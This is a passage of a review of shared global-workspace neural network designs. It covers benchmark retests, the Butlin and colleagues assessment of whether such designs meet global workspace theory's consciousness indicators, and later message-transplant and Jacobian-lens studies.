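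Differences in set-up may partly explain why the results differ. Goyal and colleagues trained for 200 passes through the triangle pictures, and Sun and colleagues for 100. Sun and colleagues also list patches of 32 by 32 pixels for this task, which divide each picture into four patches, while the original used 256 patches. With only four patches, eight slots would be no bottleneck, and there would be little empty space to ignore. It isn't clear that their version of the workspace received these large patches, because they say they generally gave rival designs the settings the original authors recommended.

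The average also didn't improve with size, and Sun and colleagues conclude that the design doesn't scale. But giving each of the four layers its own weights raised the two photograph scores by 3.2 and 4.7 points, while the triangle score fell by 19. ViTs solve the triangle task almost perfectly, so a drop that large looks more like a failure of training than a general limit on larger workspaces, though nobody has investigated it.

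On Sort-of-CLEVR the result goes the other way:

| Network | Relational (%) | Non-relational (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 73.43 | 96.31 |
| ViT-Small | 51.75 | 98.80 |
| ViT-Base | 63.35 | 99.73 |
| Set Transformer | 47.63 | 57.65 |
| Associative Transformer, small | 76.82 | 99.85 |

The workspace beat ViT-Base by ten points on relational questions, probably with far fewer parameters. It lost to both ViTs on questions about single objects, where Goyal and colleagues had reported an advantage for it. In their abstract, Sun and colleagues criticize the workspace for failing at more complex relational reasoning, but in their own relational test it beat every network except the three sizes of Associative Transformer.

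Sun and colleagues had an interest in showing that their design was better, and they chose its settings by a systematic search, so their rivals' low scores deserve some caution. The ten-point lead over ViT-Base is more credible because it did not help their case.

Their ablations give some support for limiting the workspace's capacity, though in a different design. Associative Transformer keeps ordinary attention between patches and adds a workspace to it. When they replaced the top-k bottleneck in the small version with dense attention, its average fell from 79.70 to 73.75, below ViT-Small, which has no workspace. Without the ordinary attention, the average fell to 73.31. Goyal and colleagues had found that the workspace worked better alone, so the two groups disagree about whether it should replace pairwise attention or supplement it.

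### A comparison at nearly equal size

Willems, Sun and Schuller (2026) make a more even comparison in *Exploring Synchrony for Communication in Modular Neural Networks* (this is Qiyang Sun, not the Yuwei Sun of the earlier retest). On Sort-of-CLEVR, their workspace network had 0.58 million parameters and their Transformer had 0.63 million. Both applied four layers to the same kind of patches, and the scores are averages over five runs.

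The workspace model answered 94.7 per cent of all questions correctly, and the Transformer 93.7 per cent. The gap was 0.5 points on questions about relations to one named object (98.8 against 98.3) and 2.5 points on harder questions that involve three objects (85.4 against 82.9). The workspace model also reused a single layer four times, while the Transformer had four separate layers, so reusing weights may have contributed to the gain.

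The tiny Transformer answered nearly all the questions about one named object correctly. These are of the same three types as the relational questions in the earlier retest, where ViT-Base, with more than a hundred times as many parameters, answered only 63 per cent correctly. Willems and colleagues trained on 36,000 scenes, while Sun and colleagues' dataset contained 10,000 images in all. ViT-Base was probably short of data or training, so the ten-point lead in that retest may mainly show that the workspace helps a network learn these relations sooner. This would fit the faster learning that Goyal and colleagues reported.

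Willems and colleagues were promoting their own network, SyncNet, but it scored only 91.9 per cent on Sort-of-CLEVR, so self-interest does not explain the workspace's good result there. SyncNet compared better with the other networks on SQOOP, which tests whether a network can tell if two objects stand in a given spatial relation when the two never appeared together in a training question. In the hardest version, where training paired each object with just one other, SyncNet reached 72.9 per cent and no other network exceeded 67.8, while guessing would score 50. Goyal and colleagues had expected a common channel to help with new situations, but the workspace did not solve this task.

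SyncNet also sends all its messages through one shared channel. When Willems and colleagues replaced that channel with direct attention between modules and retrained the network, it scored 72.5 per cent on the hardest SQOOP version. Its accuracy differed from the original network's by well under the variation between runs. The replacement also changed how modules select messages, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the channel. Willems and colleagues conclude that a stable division of work among the modules matters more than the mechanism that connects them.

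## Whether the design counts as a global workspace in the theory of consciousness

Global workspace theory (GWT) also starts with a division of work among modules, but a network can divide its work well without having a global workspace in the theory's sense. In *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Butlin, Long and colleagues examined whether the design of Goyal and colleagues has one, as part of a wider review of AI systems that might be conscious.

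Patrick Butlin and Robert Long led a group of 19 authors from philosophy, neuroscience and AI research that assessed both the shared global workspace and a workspace proposed by VanRullen and Kanai. The group found both designs incomplete, although its ties to them might have made it generous. Bengio, VanRullen and Kanai were all members, so they helped to judge their own work. Eric Elmoznino, who wrote the first draft of the assessment, was at Mila, where Goyal and Bengio also worked.

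### Fourteen indicators and one large assumption

Butlin and colleagues use "conscious" to mean having subjective experience, such as hearing birdsong or feeling an itch. They look for evidence of it in how an AI system processes information rather than in its behaviour, because developers can train a system to imitate people even though it works very differently. This approach relies on computational functionalism, the thesis that performing the right kind of computation is necessary and sufficient for consciousness. They call the thesis mainstream but disputed, and they adopt it for practical reasons. If it is true, a machine could be conscious, and studying how it works could help to show whether it is.

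From several scientific theories they then derive 14 indicator properties, features that make an AI system a better candidate for being conscious. Four come from GWT:

1. GWT-1: several specialised systems, or modules, that can operate in parallel.
2. GWT-2: a workspace of limited capacity, which creates a bottleneck and requires attention to select what enters.
3. GWT-3: global broadcast, so that the contents of the workspace are available to all modules.
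4. GWT-4: attention that depends on the state of the system, so that the workspace can query modules in succession to perform complex tasks.

Each indicator builds on the ones before it. According to GWT, the four are necessary and together sufficient for consciousness. Butlin and colleagues claim only that a system with more of them is a better candidate for consciousness, and they suspect that GWT-1 alone hardly raises the probability that a system is conscious.

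Even if the design met every criterion for a global workspace, many researchers would not be convinced that it was conscious. Higher-order theorists, for example, hold that a mental state is conscious only if the system monitors or represents that state, so information could be in the workspace and remain unconscious. They cite an experiment by Lau and Passingham (2006), described by Butlin and colleagues, in which people identified briefly shown shapes equally well in two conditions but reported seeing them more often in one. If experience can vary while performance stays the same, then experiments that link broadcasting to consciousness may instead have linked it to better performance.

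Other critics reject functionalism. Bengio, the philosopher David Chalmers and others continued the indicator approach in *Identifying Indicators of Consciousness in AI Systems* (2025), which Astral Codex Ten's *The New AI Consciousness Paper* praised as unusually good work for the field. In *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues point out that the 2023 and 2025 work dep ­ends on philosophical theses that not everyone accepts, such as computational functionalism. Their illustrative probabilities that current language models are conscious range from below 0.01 to roughly 0.8, depending on the assumptions, and they warn that this is not a measured range.

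The commentary *Calibration and transfer in indicator-based assessments of artificial consciousness* raises a more practical difficulty. If a method gives many systems a 30 per cent chance of being conscious, about 30 per cent of them should in fact be conscious, but nobody can check this for AI without already knowing which ones are.

### The verdict on the 2023 candidates

Butlin and colleagues cite the workspace paper in support of GWT-2, for the point that a small workspace is more efficient than pairwise communication in a large network. They also discuss it as one of two recent attempts to implement GWT.

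The other attempt is VanRullen and Kanai's. The proposed design has a bottleneck, global broadcast and state-dependent selection, and its modules are networks with clearly different functions. But Butlin and colleagues describe it as a "roadmap" rather than a working system. They consider it a substantial open question how to train its attention to choose among possible inputs, and especially how to make it control a long sequence of operations.

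Goyal and colleagues built working networks. Butlin and colleagues object that the "modules" in these networks were elements that processed tokens in a sequence or parts of an image, and that they "each contributed in similar ways to the performance of a single task". They therefore question whether the modules were specialised subsystems that could operate in parallel. They conclude that neither study produced a working system that clearly satisfies all four indicators, though they consider such a system a realistic objective.

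Butlin and colleagues discuss the design in one paragraph and a few later remarks, and they don't distinguish between the versions that Goyal and colleagues built. The versions differ enough that whether the design counts as a global workspace depends on which one is considered. In the table below, the second column gives Butlin and colleagues' comments on the design, and the last three are inferences from the published algorithms.

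| Indicator | Published comment | Transformer version | RIMs version | TIMs version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GWT-1: specialised modules | Questionable | Doubtful | Plausible | Plausible |
| GWT-2: limited workspace | Attention selects the writers; no comment on capacity | Met for the triangle images | Probably met | Selection, but no bottleneck |
| GWT-3: global broadcast | All modules receive the contents | Met | Met among the RIMs | Only within each position |
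| GWT-4: state-dependent attention and successive queries | Suitable attention mechanism | Attention only | Attention only | Attention only |

### Specialised modules and a real bottleneck

The objection about modules fits the Transformer version well. Every position applies the same weights to its own patch of the image, so the positions receive different inputs but can do nearly the same things. The objection also fits SCOFF, where the object files do the same job for different balls.

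It does not describe RIMs or TIMs, whose modules have separate parameters and are not tied to one part of the image. In the handwritten-digit task, the TIMs' mechanisms learned to separate the digits from two kinds of background. Butlin and colleagues don't require the modules' functions to be assigned before training, and they expect modules to specialise when they learn together with the workspace. By that standard, both designs arguably satisfy GWT-1.

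Part of the objection still holds, because the mechanisms that draw digits and those that draw background all help to predict the next pixel. GWT was built around processes as different as recognising a face and moving a hand, and the driving example has separate modules for sound, sight and steering. The digit network's mechanisms are far less varied. It is unclear how much this matters even under GWT, because Butlin and colleagues think the theory is most plausibly a claim about the process that integrates the modules, whatever their exact characteristics.

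The TIMs have trouble meeting GWT-2, which requires the workspace to have less capacity than all the modules together. In the digit network, the slots hold twice as many numbers as the mechanisms that write to them, so the clearest maps of specialisation come from a network without a bottleneck. The triangle network has a narrow workspace, but its modules are nearly identical.

Recurrent independent mechanisms (RIMs) may be the best compromise. Goyal and colleagues list six modules of 85 numbers each, or 510 in total, and four workspace slots. They don't state the slot length, but they give the workspace a single head of 32 numbers. If each slot is also 32 numbers long, the workspace holds 128 numbers, about a quarter of what the modules hold. They also tried a single slot, which would hold even less.

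All the versions lack "ignition", a sudden jump in activity through which, Dehaene and his colleagues hold, information enters the brain's workspace, so that a given item is either broadcast or not. Butlin and colleagues note that attention in a Transformer lacks this feature because it weights its inputs by degrees. The same is true of soft competition. Top-k competition comes closer, since the losing modules contribute nothing, but it always admits the same number of winners, however weak their signals are. Butlin and colleagues left ignition out of their four indicators and are unsure whether it is essential, so its absence doesn't settle whether the design counts as a global workspace.

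### Broadcast and successive queries

Global broadcast looks like the design's strongest point, since every module reads from the workspace, including RIMs that the current frame did not activate. But Butlin and colleagues also require information to flow back to the modules that process the system's input. In the RIMs version, the workspace sends information to the RIMs, which changes the states they use to query the next frame, but it sends nothing to the image-processing network. Whether this version fully satisfies GWT-3 therefore depends on whether that network counts as a module.

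In TIMs, each position has its own workspace, so a picture with a thousand pixels has a thousand workspaces, and the word "global" fits only loosely. Butlin and colleagues say it is hard to know what to make of systems with several workspaces, or with workspaces that do not integrate all the modules.

GWT-4 has two parts. The slots' changing queries satisfy the first, state-dependent attention, and Butlin and colleagues recommend this same mechanism.

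They also want the workspace to call on modules in a useful order. Their example is a person planning a dinner party, who looks in the fridge, remembers earlier meals, imagines how the food will taste and how the guests will get along, and then decides. The workspace would hold the goal and pass requests and interim conclusions between modules. The four-layer triangle network has room for only a short sequence, perhaps one cluster of dots after another. The reset experiment on Sort-of-CLEVR suggests that a persistent workspace helps, but Goyal and colleagues did not trace whether the slots query modules in an order that helps solve the problem.

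Butlin and colleagues expect that a workspace connected in loops with its modules could learn such sequences, although it may be very hard to find a suitable way to train it. Chateau-Laurent and VanRullen (2025) have since chained operations by routing information through a workspace, according to the survey of trained workspaces in *Does the Workspace Do the Work?*

### Why Transformers and Perceiver fell short

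Butlin and colleagues also assessed two kinds of system that were not designed as global workspaces. For an ordinary Transformer, the candidate workspace is the residual stream, the vector at each position to which every layer adds its output. Later layers can use what earlier ones added, which somewhat resembles a broadcast. But the stream is as large as the system's input, so it may not be a bottleneck. A Transformer is also not recurrent, because information in the stream passes only to later layers and never back to the parts that wrote it. Butlin and colleagues therefore see only a relatively weak case that Transformer-based language models have any of the four indicators.

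The workspace version of a Transformer avoids the second problem because Goyal and colleagues reuse one set of weights at every layer, a detail unrelated to GWT. The same module can then write at one layer and read the result at the next, and Butlin and colleagues count repeated layers with shared weights as a form of recurrence. Sun and colleagues gave each layer separate weights in their retest, so those networks are weaker candidates for GWT-3 even though they also have slots and a broadcast.

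Perceiver comes closer to a global workspace than an ordinary Transformer does. Other researchers had claimed that it implements a functioning one, and Butlin and colleagues agree that it arguably has specialised modules, a bottleneck and state-dependent attention. But it clearly lacks global broadcast. Its input modules generally receive nothing from the central array, and when it has several output modules, a query attached to the input determines which one acts. Goyal and colleagues had made nearly the same objection, that Perceiver does not maintain the different specialists' representations.

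Butlin and colleagues also object that Perceiver can take in only as many successive inputs as it has reading layers, and must then be reset for the next task. A similar objection could be made to the workspace in a four-layer Transformer, which starts afresh with every picture. The RIMs version can continue for as long as the video lasts. On these criteria it seems a better candidate than Perceiver, although Butlin and colleagues do not rank the two.

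### Testing whether modules use the broadcast

All these judgements concern what a network contains, but a trained network might have every component and still solve its task some other way. Butlin and colleagues say more generally that architecture, training and behaviour are not always enough to settle whether a system has an indicator. They also leave open whether information becomes conscious when the workspace selects it or when other modules take it up.

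In November 2026, Diaoxuan He and Linqian Wu proposed a test of this uptake in *Does the Workspace Do the Work?*. In their main task, one module can access records of who holds each object, and another can access records of where each person is. The network needs both sets of records to answer "Where is the football?" If cutting the channel makes the network fail, the channel is necessary, but its role remains unclear. The first module may have sent the holder's name for the second to look up, or a finished answer for it to pass on.

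He and Wu separate these cases by transplanting a message from one run into another. In the original run, Jeff has the football and is in the room, and Bill is in the hospital. The message comes from a run where Bill has the football and is in the kitchen. After the transplant, a receiver that ignores the message outputs "room", and one that relays the other run's answer outputs "kitchen". A receiver that combines the message with its own records looks up Bill's location and outputs "hospital".

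To check the method, He and Wu built four small networks with a division of work fixed in advance. The method identified this division correctly in all 4,096 cases. In their main language models, transplanting one message produced the combined answer in 97 per cent of cases.

Two further results show how little the architecture determines about the way a network uses its workspace. He and Wu trained a pair of models that differed only in their training data. Both answered almost every question correctly and failed without the workspace, but one relayed in 511 of 512 cases and the other combined in all 512. In another design, a single module could read all the records, and the part that produces the answer could also read the workspace directly. This network had specialised modules, competition and a broadcast to every module, but the one module with access to the records was working out the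 answers alone. Blanking out the broadcast changed no answers, and when He and Wu also blanked out the slot that gave the modules the goal, 2,017 of 2,048 answers were still correct.

### The test on a slot workspace

He and Wu also trained two models with a workspace in the style of Goyal and colleagues, made of four slots with 160 numbers each. Transplanting one message produced the combined answer in 235 of 512 cases in one model and 213 in the other. Without a transplant, the models gave that answer by chance in 22 and 24 cases, respectively.

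These rates are far below 97 per cent, but a slot workspace keeps information from earlier messages. When He and Wu replaced all three of the sender's messages, the models gave the combined answer in 432 and 416 cases. They gave it about as often (433 and 416) when they received the combined facts as ordinary input, so the transplant worked about as well as it could have.

They then checked how the message affected the receiver. After transplanting a single message, they restored the queries that the receiver had originally made to its own memory and left everything else in place. They also did the reverse, installing only the changed queries in an untouched run. Both checks came out as expected in 277 of the 286 answers that the transplant had changed in one model, and in 264 of 280 in the other. The message had therefore worked by changing what the receiver looked up.

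So a workspace of this type can do what GWT requires of a broadcast, at least for one receiver. A separate test by He and Wu is closer to what "global" means, because three receivers with different records must each reach a different answer from the same message, but they did not run it on the slot models. They had also split the records between modules from the start, which gave the network the specialised modules that the original work may not have had.

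He and Wu did not test the networks that Goyal and colleagues trained. In the triangle network, the position that produces the verdict can learn about the picture only through the slots, so it must be using them if it does better than chance. But that position could still be relaying a verdict worked out elsewhere. The TIMs are harder to judge because information can also travel by ordinary attention. Switching off their workspace could be misleading, as He and Wu found with a network that had two routes between its modules. When the workspace was blanked out, the network's two trained versions lost only 22 and 6 of 512 answers, yet transplanted messages moved 76 and 134 answers to the combined answer.

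### Workspaces that nobody designed

A workspace may also develop in a network without slots. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) report in *Verbalizable representations form a global workspace in language models* that ordinary language models contain a small set of representations with several hallmarks of a global workspace. Their method, the Jacobian lens, measures how a small change in a model's internal state would affect its final state, averaged over many texts. The lens can use this average to translate an internal state into a ranked list of words, showing which concepts are readable there before the model answers.

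*Probing the "Conscious" Mind* extends this method to models that process both pictures and text. Altering the concepts that the lens picked out could redirect the models' answers to questions that took several steps of reasoning, so later processing was using those concepts. The paper states that it makes no claim of consciousness or subjective experience.

These findings give some reason to doubt the 2023 verdict about Transformers. A small set of shared representations within the residual stream could be a bottleneck even if the whole stream is not. The findings alone do not answer the objection that the parts writing to the stream get nothing back from it. He and Wu add that a workspace found this way shares the stream with everything else the model computes, so information may also take other routes. They regard such representations as the natural next target for their test. So far they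 have tried it on one ordinary language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, at a point where they knew the message was a name that the model had generated and later had to look up in a table of locker codes. Transplanting the name raised the number of combined answers from 12 to 71 out of 128.
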